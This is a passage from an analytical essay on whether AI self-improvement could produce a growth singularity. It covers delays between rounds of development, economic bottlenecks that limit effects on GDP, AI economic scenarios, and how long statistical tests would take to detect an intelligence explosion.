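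The function f(A) = A × log A, Ord's earlier example of growth that accelerates forever without a singularity, lies between these two cases. If the first doubling takes a year, all the doublings of a hyperbola with B equal to 1 fit within two years. With A × log A, the doubling times shrink roughly like 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year. Ten doublings take 2.9 years and a million take 14.4 years. The total has no upper limit, so growth never reaches a singularity.

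Ord suggests one way this could happen. If A is the number of automated researchers, and each becomes slightly more productive as A grows, their combined output could be proportional to A × log A. Without delays, this is a narrow case, because raising log A to the power 1.01 is enough to produce a singularity.

A rising growth rate therefore does not by itself show that a singularity is coming. If capability grows by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, capability is finite at every date, even though a forecaster might fit a hyperbola to the first three months. Whether a singularity occurs depends on the whole future path of f(A), and we cannot infer that path from measurements over a limited range without an assumption about its shape.

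### When each round takes time

Ord compares the AI feedback loop to a microphone placed 30 metres from its loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back to the microphone, so the volume rises in steps. Listeners hear a smooth rise because the steps are so short, but a step in AI development can last months.

To include the steps, Ord replaces the continuous equation with a difference equation, which gives the level after each round:

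next level = current level + f(current level)

The generation time is the time it takes to go around the loop once. Suppose it is always one year, that f(A) = A², and that A starts at 1.

| Round | Capability at the end | Growth during the round | Equivalent doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2 | 2-fold | 12 months |
| 2nd | 6 | 3-fold | 7.6 months |
| 3rd | 42 | 7-fold | 4.3 months |
| 4th | 1,806 | 43-fold | 2.2 months |
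| 5th | 3.3 million | 1,807-fold | 1.1 months |

The continuous version of this rule reaches infinity after one year. With one-year rounds, capability has only doubled by then, and it stays finite after any number of years because a finite number of finite steps can't add up to infinity. Growth is still faster than exponential, and the doubling time falls towards zero even though each round still takes a year.

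A singularity is possible only if infinitely many rounds fit into a limited time. Ord proves that one occurs exactly when two conditions hold:

- The lengths of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
- Capability eventually passes every finite level as the rounds continue.

A singularity requires both conditions, however easily one of them is met. Suppose the nth round lasts 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Capability soon becomes enormous, but there is no singularity because the total length of the rounds is infinite. If the nth round instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A, there is a singularity, because the total length is finite and A still grows without limit.

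That singularity would arrive after about 101 years, and a year beforehand A would have risen by only about 460. The loop in the table has no singularity, yet it reaches 3.3 million in five years. Whether a model contains a singularity is therefore a poor guide to how abrupt the change would be.

### Solomonoff's loop with a minimum generation time

*The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) describes an early version of this loop. At the time, the computing power that a dollar could buy doubled about every four years. Solomonoff reasoned that once artificial researchers matched the whole community of human computer scientists, the combined workforce would be twice as large and the next doubling would take two years. More computing power would then buy more artificial researchers, who would shorten the doubling time again.

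In Ord's simplified version, the doublings take 2 years, 1 year, 6 months and so on, and the singularity comes at the end of year 4. Solomonoff's own equations also include spending. If a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the human community has, the equations reach infinity after about 4.6 years. With a hundredth of that spending, they reach it after about 21.5 years. Solomonoff took the infinity to mean that the equations had broken down, but thought research capacity was quite likely to grow a hundredfold before that happened.

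Now suppose no round can be shorter than some minimum length. The next table shows computing power per dollar in the simplified version for two possible minimums.

| Time since the start | No minimum | Three-month minimum | One-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 years | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3.75 years | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 4 years | infinite | 32 | 64 |
| 5 years | – | 512 | 262,000 |
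| 6 years | – | 8,192 | 1.1 billion |

The three paths are identical for three and three-quarter years, so no one could distinguish them using data from that period. After that, either minimum removes the singularity and growth becomes exponential. Growth is still extremely fast, at 16-fold a year with a three-month minimum and 4,096-fold with a one-month minimum, compared with about 1.4-fold at the start. The single-curve reading would describe the first four years well, and the step reading would describe the growth after that.

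Ord expects a minimum delay because many steps in AI development can be shortened only so far. Designing a new way to manufacture chips can take decades, and improving how a company trains its models takes months. An AI agent can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but if the model stays the same, those improvements probably run out quickly. The fast exponential growth would eventually end as capability approached a physical limit or the data available for learning ran out.

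### A fixed delay and a shrinking one

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* adds a delay to the previous section's equation for automated research. Companies need D months to deploy an improvement, so the research workforce available today depends on the software of D months ago, but the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on today's software. In this model, any fixed delay prevents a singularity, however large the returns ratio r is.

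The proof considers one delay period at a time. During the first D months, the size of the workforce depends only on software that already existed, so software can improve by only a finite amount. The improved software determines the workforce for the next D months, and the same argument applies again. Software would therefore need infinitely many periods of D months to reach an infinite level.

With the central estimates from the previous section and no delay, the singularity comes after 17 to 19 months, depending on how we define the initial doubling time. With a three-month delay, the logarithm of software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, which means that quality itself is squared. Software quality would go from 100 times its starting level to 10,000 times that level about six months later, and to 100 million times six months after that.

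This result doesn't cover a loop in which some improvements feed back immediately. Mathematically, even a small instant loop would bring the singularity back if its own returns were high enough and never ran out. Better prompts and cheaper ways of running a model feed back almost instantly, so applying the result to real AI research depends on Ord's argument that such improvements soon run out.

A delay that keeps shrinking slows growth much less. Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers the training run for each new model, which then took about three months. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for training, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time. On Forethought's central estimate, software has to double five times before the pace of software progress doubles. Retraining raises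 this to six, because one of the doublings goes into shortening training runs, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

Retraining would slow a sudden takeoff more than a gradual one, as long as training runs can keep getting shorter. Companies that automate research suddenly would start with long training runs, while those that automate it gradually would probably have shortened theirs already. In one of Forethought's simulations, the singularity takes 5 months to arrive with no retraining, 10 months if the first training run lasts 30 days, and 16 months if it lasts 100 days.

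### Large steps within one loop

Delays slow growth but can also make it less smooth. In the loop with one-year rounds, capability goes from 42 to 1,806 in a single step, with no finished system in between. This weakens Christiano's point that people can study a weaker system before a stronger one arrives. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI.

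A company could still stop a training run halfway and test the unfinished model, so whether the jump surprises everyone depends partly on what companies choose to test and publish.

Progress can also come in steps without any delay if useful ideas are large and arrive at random. In another version of the model in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, ideas arrive faster as software improves and take effect immediately. If each idea improves software by 1%, there is a 90% chance that the singularity occurs between 15.5 and 17.9 months after the start. If each idea doubles software quality, the singularity still occurs, but the 90% range widens to between 9.7 and 31.9 months.

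Recent AI progress shows how steps can add up to a fairly smooth trend. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen roughly linearly, by 14 points a year, since the first reasoning models in September 2024. The individual records were much less regular. OpenAI's o1 raised the record by 6 points after 96 days, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro by 2 points after another 104 days, and OpenAI's o3 by 2.4 points only 16 days later. The scores are uncertain by a few points, so some of this unevenness may be measurement error.

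The trend is smoother than one company's progress because the lead passes among several companies. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position on the index has changed 17 times since February 2024, and the median time at the top was about seven weeks.

World output is the sum of far more feedback loops, and many steps of similar size can add up to a smooth curve, as with the small S-curves discussed earlier. A smooth historical curve is therefore weak evidence that each process behind it was smooth.

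Steps in each industry's output disappear from the total only if they come at different times. Suppose 50 equally large industries each increase their output by 50% once a year. If the increases are spread evenly over the year, total output rises by about 1% a week. If all 50 industries depended on the same AI model and could use each new version immediately, a single release could raise total output by 50%. The farms and workshops of the past had no comparable shared source of improvement. AI could therefore make total output grow less smoothly than it did in the past, although firms adopting it at different speeds would spread out the steps.

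### Whether the steps grow depends on the scale

There is no agreed way to measure A. Chess programs' Elo ratings have risen roughly linearly, but Elo is a logarithmic scale, so their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially. Steps in AI capability could likewise look equal on one scale and grow rapidly on another.

Ord shows that the presence of a singularity is less sensitive to this choice, because when a quantity goes to infinity, so does its logarithm. But some measures can become infinite without anything extraordinary happening. For example, the average time a machine runs before making a mistake becomes infinite when it stops making mistakes. Ord thinks the time horizons published by the AI evaluation organization METR have a similar problem. They measure how long the tasks a model can complete would take a human, so an infinite horizon could mean perfect reliability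 on a fairly narrow set of tasks.

The most useful measure of an AI system's effect on the feedback loop would be how much it speeds up the next round of AI development, since an AI that never makes mistakes on routine office work might add little to AI research.

### How long a round takes now

Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, both for the initial training of a model and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. For now, the intervals between releases and the training times provide indirect evidence, and they have moved in opposite directions.

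Releases have become much more frequent. Segreto's *The Release Clock* counts major models from seven companies and finds that the average gap between releases fell from 38 days in 2023 to 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. *中美AI模型开发周期缩短至1/3，平均44天* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 财闻, relays a Nikkei report that American and Chinese developers' average release cycle had been 44 days since April, a third of its earlier length. But *Plotting AI model release cadence* finds that releases sped up at only two of five companies.

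The shorter gaps don't show that the loop takes only days. If seven companies took turns, a gap of 8 days between releases would mean 56 days between releases at each company. A single company can also have separate product lines that overlap. 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026) reports that Anthropic's average gap fell from 46 days in the first half of 2026 to 26 in the second. But the release dates it gives for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 are 57 and 60 days apart, so this product line did not speed up.

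A release also needn't mark a complete round. A company may use a model in its own research before releasing it, or take several releases to act on an idea the model helped find. Research continues while the next model trains, so one round can begin before another ends.

Epoch AI estimates that the time companies spent training their leading language models grew by about 40% a year from 2020 and would reach an economic limit of roughly nine months around 2027. The limit exists because a long run commits a company to the chips and algorithms it had at the beginning. If their combined quality improves at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that must end on a given date achieves results proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L is 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so g is 1.4 per year and the best length is 8.6 months.

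This calculation suggests that training runs would get shorter if AI research accelerated. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would be about 32 days, and even faster progress would shorten it further. Economic incentives alone therefore set no minimum generation time. A minimum would have to come from physical work, such as building chips and running experiments, or from a rule. Ord's list of possible restrictions includes enforced pauses and monthly speed limits on capability. Requiring each round to last at least a month would remove the singularity from the models, but Solomonoff's loop would still allow 4,096-fold growth a year.

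## How AI capability turns into measured output

Automated research could make AI software improve explosively without having the same effect on gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. Firms have to start using the AI before it adds to output, and even then the rest of the economy limits how much it adds.

AI's effect on GDP has been small so far. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's model of the US economy to estimate that building data centres has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, because the US imports most of the equipment. The accompanying rise in share prices brings the total to about 0.6%. Both effects come from extra spending. Furman also sees signs that AI is making workers more productive, but considers them small and debatable.

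### When half the work becomes almost free

Suppose AI can do half of an economy's work and becomes ten times as productive at it every year. People do the other half, where productivity never changes. Workers whose tasks AI takes over immediately move to the remaining tasks.

The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how strongly buyers shift toward one thing when it becomes cheaper relative to another. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, set it to 0.5. At that value, if AI's half becomes 100 times cheaper relative to the human half, the amount people buy of it relative to the human half rises only tenfold, so their relative spending on it falls to a tenth of what it was.

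| Year | Productivity in AI's half | AI's half as a share of spending | Total output | Increase over the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 1 | – |
| 1 | 10 | 24% | 2.3 | 131% |
| 2 | 100 | 9% | 3.3 | 43% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 3% | 3.8 | 14% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 1% | 3.9 | 4% |

AI improves as quickly in the fourth year as in the first, but by then it hardly affects growth. An improvement adds to total output in proportion to what people spend on what improved, and by the fourth year they spend almost nothing on AI's half. However good AI becomes, output can't exceed four times its starting level. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who noticed in 1967 that fast-improving sectors such as farming often shrink as a share of the economy.

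To explain a slow start, we also need delays in adoption, because with bottlenecks alone output more than doubles in the first year. Suppose AI can do its half of the work for free from the first day, but firms take 20 years to hand it over, at 2.5% of all work per year. Output still rises fourfold, but growth is only 5% a year at the beginning and 10% at the end.

Adoption figures can overstate how much firms use AI. In late 2025, 18% of US firms used AI, but most used it for only a few tasks. Korinek and colleagues therefore assume that in mid-2026 AI performed 10% of the work it could affect, or 1.4% of all work.

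Capital is another source of delay. In the same paper, buildings and equipment are worth 3.5 years of output. If that ratio stays the same, growth of 2% a year requires net investment of 7% of output, and growth of 10% requires 35%. Growth of 30% would require 105%, more than the economy produces. Explosive growth therefore requires capital that produces much more per dollar than today's does.

Some benefits may never appear in GDP. If someone uses a free chatbot instead of paying for advice, they may be better off while measured output falls.

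### When automation makes growth accelerate

The standard formal treatment of these bottlenecks is Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*. Machines perform a fraction b of all tasks and people perform the rest. With K units of capital, L workers and general technology A, output is

Y = A × [b^(1−ρ) × K^ρ + (1 − b)^(1−ρ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is below zero, which means that σ is below 1. When σ is 0.5, ρ is −1 and the formula becomes

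Y = A / [b² / K + (1 − b)² / L]

As capital becomes plentiful, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero, and output approaches A × L / (1 − b)². Labour on the remaining tasks then determines how much the economy can produce.

This has the same basic form as Hanson's formula for combining growth modes, but with a negative power, so the slower-growing part eventually determines total growth rather than the faster one. A new AI sector could double every two weeks and still not start a new growth mode if the economy needed something else that grew at 2% a year.

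Whether automation accelerates growth depends on how b changes:

- If b stops rising at some level below 1, its effect on growth fades to zero.
- If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year, growth is steady. With σ at 0.5, taking over 1% of them a year produces growth of 2%.
- If that fraction rises, growth accelerates.
- If b reaches 1, labour is no longer a bottleneck. Output is then A × K, and growth accelerates if A also rises, as in the earlier case of machines that make more machines.

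Aghion and colleagues emphasize the case of steady growth because automation continued for decades in the last century without making growth accelerate. In their example, machines eventually do almost everything, yet workers still earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. For growth to accelerate, AI would have to automate the remaining tasks faster than earlier machines did, or automate all of them.

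The same reasoning applies to research. In the published version of their paper, Aghion and colleagues conclude that bottlenecks can prevent explosive growth even when AI automates much of the work of producing ideas. But AEI's *Transformative growth with AI is likely. Explosive growth is science fiction* quotes later work by Charles Jones, one of Aghion's co-authors, showing that growth can explode if capital replaces all labour in both production and research. The reason is the same as in Roodman's example of an economy that invests in every input.

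Jones and Tonetti (2026) extend this approach to US history. They estimate that machines' productivity at a given task has risen at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's, so the gains from automation come mainly from moving tasks to machines that keep improving. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) says Jones and Tonetti's model implies that AI will raise output by only 4% by 2040, and that a growth explosion might become detectable some time after 2100.

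### Whether explosive growth needs exact parameter values

Critics often object that models of explosive growth work only if their parameters have exactly the right values. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) illustrates this with a model in which output is proportional to K^α, where K is capital. If α is slightly below 1, each extra unit of capital adds less output than the last, and the growth rate falls toward zero. If α is exactly 1, the growth rate is constant, and if α is slightly above 1, output becomes infinite in finite time.

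However, a model that includes research doesn't need α to be so high. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) use an estimate that research adds 0.32 to the returns from investment, so growth explodes whenever α is above 0.68. The Foundation for American Innovation expects the 0.32 figure to fall towards zero with an enormous number of AI researchers. This is a better objection than the one about exact values, because it concerns something we could measure.

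Trammell and Korinek (2023) show in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* that growth can speed up greatly without a singularity. Suppose machines can replace all workers but the economy also needs land, which earns 5% of income. The fixed supply of land keeps growth exponential. But the long-run growth rate equals the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that doesn't go to capital, and automation lowers that share from 67% to 5%. If technology improves by 1% a year, growth rises from 1.5% to 20%. The exact parameter values determine whether the curve has a singularity but matter much less for whether growth becomes very fast.

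The elasticity σ also has a threshold at 1, above which better AI can raise output without limit even if people still do half the tasks. But output changes smoothly as σ crosses 1. In the example where AI does half the work, a thousandfold improvement in its productivity multiplies output by 3.8 if σ is 0.5, by 18 if it is 0.9, by 32 if it is 1, and by 57 if it is 1.1. A modest error in σ therefore changes the forecast severalfold, and we have little evidence about what σ will be once AI can do most office work.

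### The Anthropic Institute's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues, including Charles Jones, wrote their paper for the Anthropic Institute. They model the US economy to the start of 2030 and give no probabilities for their scenarios. In their model, AI affects only "cognitive" occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office work, which employ 62% of workers.

| At the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
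|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on that work | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

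We can estimate the productivity gain by multiplying labour's share of income by the share of work done with AI and by the gain on that work, measured as a logarithm. In the substantial scenario this gives 0.6 × 0.12 × 0.45, or about 3%. Extra capital accounts for most of the remaining rise in GDP. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* describes two well-known papers that use the same formula but reach very different forecasts because they choose different inputs. The scenarios are also sensitive to their inputs, because small differences in several of them multiply into a large difference in the result.

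The 15.4% growth in the extreme scenario comes mainly from AI taking over existing work very quickly. AI's share of all work rises from 17% to 30% in the final year, when productivity grows by 7.3%. Because employment is falling, the rest of the growth must come from extra capital. Faster research contributes little, raising growth in the stock of ideas from 1.67% to 2.02% a year. The paper calls its estimate of the research effect a lower bound, since the model leaves out some ways in which better research could speed up automation.

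The paper doesn't report growth for each year, but its equations determine how much work AI does and how fast GDP would grow if displaced workers found new jobs immediately.

| Year in the extreme scenario | AI's share of all work at the end | GDP growth if workers could change jobs at once |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 7.5% | 7% |
| 2028 | 17% | 13% |
| 2029 | 30% | 19% |

In the full model, many displaced workers stay unemployed, which lowers growth in 2029 from 19% to 15.4%. Growth averages about 7% a year between mid-2026 and the start of 2029. Growth rises far faster than on Roodman's hyperbola, where it takes 42 years to go from 3% to 10%. Output accelerates without a jump in any input, because AI's reach and its adoption both follow S-curves and are in their steep middle parts at the same time.

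Growth would stop accelerating if AI never went beyond cognitive work. When we extend the same equations past 2030, still assuming that workers change jobs immediately, growth peaks at about 22% during 2030 and falls to 16% during 2032. A hyperbola fitted to the years before 2030 would predict a singularity, even though AI in the model is running out of cognitive work to take over. The paper stops at 2030 largely because it leaves out advances in robotics, which could keep growth rising by letting AI do physical work.

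The growth in capital may be the least plausible part of the extreme scenario. By January 2030 the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. The extra capital is worth about one and a half times that year's GDP, and building it would take roughly half of US output between mid-2026 and 2030, on top of normal investment. The model allows for foreign finance and doesn't track saving, so it doesn't rule this out. If investors respond only a third as strongly to higher returns, AI raises GDP by 21% instead of 32%.

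Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model, says the extreme scenario would probably need self-improving AI and rapid adoption. Some outside reviewers thought the scenario was better read as a thought experiment. More than one reviewer thought the model might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

### The case for growth of 4–5%

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) are extremely optimistic about what AI will be able to do, but think growth above 10% a year is extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They consider 4–5% a much more reasonable baseline, and point out that even this would be a massive change.

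One suggestion is to ask first how much richer we expect to be in 15 years, then work out the growth rate. If the answer is twice as rich, average growth is 4.7% a year. Growth of 16.6% a year would make us ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30.

This check is useful for forecasts of sustained growth but less useful for forecasts of a late acceleration. An economy that grew by 3% a year for 12 years and then by 15% a year for three would end up only 2.2 times as rich, which sounds no more extreme than doubling. Both a hyperbola and a new growth mode put most of the growth at the end.

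Moll and Imas accept that standard growth theory allows an explosion. Their argument is that five assumptions must all hold for double-digit growth to happen in practice:

- AI quickly automates work throughout the economy.
- People keep spending heavily on what AI produces, and not mainly on human services, scarce physical resources or other things that AI can't fully produce.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
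- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research, making technology improve explosively.

Not all of these seem necessary. The extreme Anthropic scenario reaches 15.4% growth with almost no help from research and with AI doing only 30% of all work, so automation can be far from complete. In the model described in Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth can exceed 20% when AI has automated 30% of tasks, although growth above 30% requires automating 50–70%. Davidson and colleagues' threshold for accelerating growth is lower, at 13%.

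The assumption about spending is harder to dismiss because growth faded so quickly in the example where AI does half the work. Epoch AI's result also depends on how easily AI's output can replace other things.

In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, Besiroglu answers the wider doubt about double-digit growth by noting that poorer countries have grown that fast many times while catching up with richer ones. This shows that an economy can build homes and factories that quickly and find buyers for what it produces. But those countries could copy methods and buy machines that already existed elsewhere. For the richest countries to grow as fast, AI would have to make creating new methods and machines nearly as easy as copying them.

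These arguments make 4–5% growth a sensible central forecast for the next 10–15 years, but calling growth above 10% in a single year near the end of that period "extremely unlikely" seems too strong. A few years of rapid adoption could be enough to produce it, and we know little about how quickly firms would adopt AI that could do most office work without supervision.

Moll and Andrew Ho have also bet on a related claim, staking $240,000 against $60,000 from William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). MacAskill's side wins if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, US real GDP per person is at least 15% above the highest level reached a year or more earlier. The bet is fair if the chance of that is 20%. The extreme Anthropic scenario would just meet the condition by early 2030, since continuous growth of 15.4% amounts to an increase of about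 17% over a year.

### Smooth output from a sudden jump

The two readings of history are both based on output, so they can miss how abruptly the technology behind it changed. In the earlier example, AI can suddenly do half of all work for free, and firms take 20 years to adopt it. Ignoring other sources of growth, output after t years is

Y = (1 − 0.025 × t)^(−2)

This is exactly a hyperbola with a feedback exponent B of 0.5, heading for a singularity in year 40. (With other elasticities below 1, B is 1 − σ.) The curve is smooth until year 20, when AI has taken over everything it can do and growth stops. The growth comes from one jump in capability and a steady rate of adoption, with no feedback from output. But someone who fitted Roodman's model to the curve would find an exponent close to his estimate of 0.55 for world history, and would conclude that output was feeding back into its own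 growth. The closeness to Roodman's estimate is a coincidence, but the example shows that output can follow a hyperbolic curve even when the technology changes suddenly.

By the four-year test there is no takeoff of either kind in this example, because output never doubles within a year.

Output can also accelerate abruptly while AI capability improves gradually. Suppose the share of work that AI can do for free rises by 3 percentage points a year for ten years. If firms adopt it immediately, output doubles over the decade, with average growth of about 7% a year. If regulations and old computer systems hold firms back for seven years and firms then catch up in three, growth averages 24% a year during the catch-up. On a graph of GDP, the catch-up would look like the start of a new growth mode.

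The same caution applies to Hanson's estimate that the transition to industry took about 430 years. That figure measures how long output took to change, and the key inventions could have come much faster or in several separate bursts.

Bottlenecks could also make the last stage of automation the most abrupt. With σ at 0.5 and plentiful capital, automating the first 5% of tasks raises output by 11%, but going from 90% to 95% quadruples it, because twice as many workers are available for each remaining task. This is a reason to take seriously Yudkowsky's claim that output may not be the first thing to change, even if AI systems hide nothing. GDP could respond weakly to AI for years and then rise very quickly once AI could do the last few essential tasks, unless a shortage of machines or customers who still wanted a human slowed the final stage.

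## How soon data could tell acceleration from steady growth

Output may respond late to AI, so AI progress itself is a better place to look for early warning. That progress is irregular, so a few quick improvements in a row could be luck or the start of an acceleration, and how long it takes to tell which is a statistical question.

### Improvements that arrive at random

Xiaoyu Li and colleagues study this question in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, using the model described earlier. In that model, improvements arrive at random times but more often as software gets better, and each one multiplies software quality by the same factor.

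The quantity ℓ measures how much the natural logarithm of the arrival rate rises with each improvement:

ℓ = B × ln(1 + h)

Here h is the proportional gain in quality, so h is 1 if each improvement doubles quality. If h is 1 and B is 0.39, the central estimate for fully automated research, then ℓ is 0.27. Each doubling raises the arrival rate by 31%, so the average wait falls to 76% of the previous one.

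Random variation easily hides a change of this size. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months on average, it has a one in ten chance of taking less than about two weeks and a one in ten chance of taking more than ten months. The second doubling would be quicker than the first 57% of the time, compared with 50% if nothing had changed.

### The test and the two-thirds power

Li and colleagues ask how many improvements an observer must see to distinguish a rising arrival rate from a constant one. The observer knows the initial rate and the value ℓ would have if progress were accelerating, waits for a fixed number of improvements, and then decides once. For the chance of error to be at most 5% in either direction, the number needed is approximately

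n = 3.19 × ℓ^(−2/3)

The exponent comes from how quickly evidence accumulates. After k improvements, the logarithm of the arrival rate differs between the two hypotheses by k × ℓ. The evidence from a single waiting time is roughly proportional to the square of that difference, so later waits provide much more evidence than the first few, which provide almost none. Summing the squares over n improvements gives total evidence proportional to ℓ² × n³. A reliable decision needs a fixed amount of evidence, so n³ must be proportional to 1/ℓ², and n to ℓ^(−2/3). If ℓ is eight times smaller, the observer needs four times as many improvements.

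If progress is accelerating, the evidence typically favors acceleration over steady growth by only about 1.5 to 1 after four doublings, but by about 100 to 1 after nine. The evidence builds up so quickly by then that cutting the error rate from 5% to 1% takes only about 26% more doublings.

The formula is most accurate when ℓ is small. For doublings it gives 7.6, while the exact answer is 9. The next table uses the exact numbers, with B = 0.39 and an initial pace equivalent to one doubling every 4.5 months.

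| Each improvement raises quality by | Improvements needed | Average months until the decision | Pace of progress by then (start = 1) | Average months left (5–95% range) | Share of the expected time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 | 1.7 | 10.1 (9.4–10.8) | 60% |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 | 3 | 5.6 (4.4–6.9) | 33% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 9 | 17.3 | 11 | 1.7 (0.9–2.8) | 9% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 5 | 24.9 | 90 | 0.3 (0.1–0.6) | 1% |

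The last two columns refer to the time left before the model's singularity. Much more time is left when improvements are small, because the same progress then provides more observations and random variation averages out sooner. If each improvement is 1%, the observer can tell acceleration from steady growth when software is about 3.6 times as good as at the start. If each improvement is a doubling, the observer can't tell until software is 512 times as good and progress is already 11 times faster.

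The warning time depends heavily on how lumpy progress is, which we don't know. Real AI research combines many small refinements with occasional large advances, and no measurement corresponds directly to h. The table is most useful for showing how much lumpiness matters, since its dates depend on the assumed starting pace.

The same approach gives a rough answer for world output. Suppose growth starts at 3% a year and follows a hyperbola with B equal to 0.55, while booms and slumps typically move each year's growth up or down by 1.5 percentage points. Even an observer who knew these figures would need about 24 years to tell the hyperbola from steady growth with a 5% chance of error. By then, growth would have reached 5% and the singularity would be 36 years away. Real booms and slumps often last several years, which would lengthen the wait.

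### Forecasting the time left

Suppose the observer already knows that progress is accelerating, and also knows the model and its parameters. If improvements are doublings, the average time left at every stage is 4.2 times the current expected doubling time, with a 5% to 95% range of 2.1 to 7.1 times. The average time left is therefore 19 months when the expected doubling time is 4.5 months, and about 50 days when it is 12 days.

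The forecast error therefore shrinks in days but remains typically 37% of the time left, and even the best possible forecast can't reduce that percentage. If each improvement is 1%, the typical error is about 4%. The date is less predictable when improvements vary in size than when they are equal, given the same current arrival rate and average time left.

The movement of the forecast date is also misleading. In this model, a long wait doesn't make the next improvement more likely to come soon, so each day without one moves the forecast singularity a day later. When the improvement arrives, the date jumps earlier by the average wait, which is 4.5 months for the first doubling. Someone who saw the date move later for months might conclude that the danger was decreasing, even though the chance of an improvement the next day had not changed.

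The low end of the range is the useful number for planning. A response that takes 12 months and must be ready with 95% probability has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, which is already shorter. If a government started a year-long response on the day research became fully automated at that pace, it would have an 86% chance of finishing in time. If it first waited for the nine doublings that the test requires, it would have a 95% chance of having at least about 26 days left.

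On these assumptions, a slow response has to begin before the acceleration shows up in the data, based on a judgment about what automation will do. With 1% improvements, however, waiting for the test would still leave more than nine months with 95% probability.

### When the exponent is uncertain

These forecasts treat B as known. If B could be very close to zero, the average time to the singularity is infinite, even when the average includes only cases in which a singularity is certain to occur.

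By the earlier rule for a smooth hyperbola, the time to the singularity is 1 / (B × growth rate). If software initially doubles every 4.5 months, the times are:

| B | Time to the singularity |
|---|---|
| 0.39 | 17 months |
| 0.1 | 5.4 years |
| 0.01 | 54 years |
| 0.001 | 541 years |

If all values of B near zero are about equally likely, a value between 0.001 and 0.01 is a tenth as likely as one between 0.01 and 0.1, but it implies a wait ten times as long. The two ranges therefore contribute equally to the average wait. Each range ten times smaller adds the same amount again, so the average is infinite.

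The median wait is still informative, but an "expected date" is a poor summary of such a forecast because a small chance of an extremely slow acceleration can dominate it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a distribution for the returns ratio r that matches one of the published 90% intervals, from 0.73 to 2.09. It gives a 74% chance that r is above 1, which produces a singularity in the model. In those cases the median wait is about 17 months, with a 15% chance of more than five years and a 7% chance of more than ten. Other distributions would give different numbers.

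### Why a real observer would need longer

The test gives the observer several advantages that nobody watching AI would have.

Li and colleagues expect that an observer who doesn't know the initial arrival rate would need about 1.59 times as many improvements as one who does, although they have not proved this. If each improvement is a doubling, that observer would need roughly 14 instead of nine, leaving about 2% of the expected time, or less than two weeks. If each improvement is 1%, the observer would need about 207 instead of 130, leaving 45% of the time.

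The observer also knows how strong the acceleration would be. If ℓ could be any positive number, no fixed number of improvements would be enough to tell acceleration from steady growth, because a sufficiently weak acceleration looks the same as none. Anyone running a real test would have to specify the weakest acceleration worth detecting.

Deciding only once also lowers the risk of a false alarm. Someone who checked after every improvement would have many chances to be misled by luck, and would need stronger evidence at each check to compensate.

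The test also assumes that any acceleration is at full strength from the first improvement. If B instead rises gradually from zero, the change is hard to notice at first. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a different model, and adds that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the feedback sustains itself.

Finally, the observer in the test sees every improvement when it happens, while outsiders see papers, product releases and benchmark scores, often months later. Someone who saw only major releases would have only part of the observer's information, so they could do no better on the test and would usually do worse.

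Even before the waits shortened, however, an observer who knew from outside the record that AI had taken over most research tasks would have reason to expect acceleration. Chan and colleagues think governments should consider requiring AI companies to report how much of their research AI does and how fast their algorithms improve, because extensive automation could happen without outsiders knowing. They acknowledge that no one has yet defined an intelligence explosion precisely enough to detect its onset.

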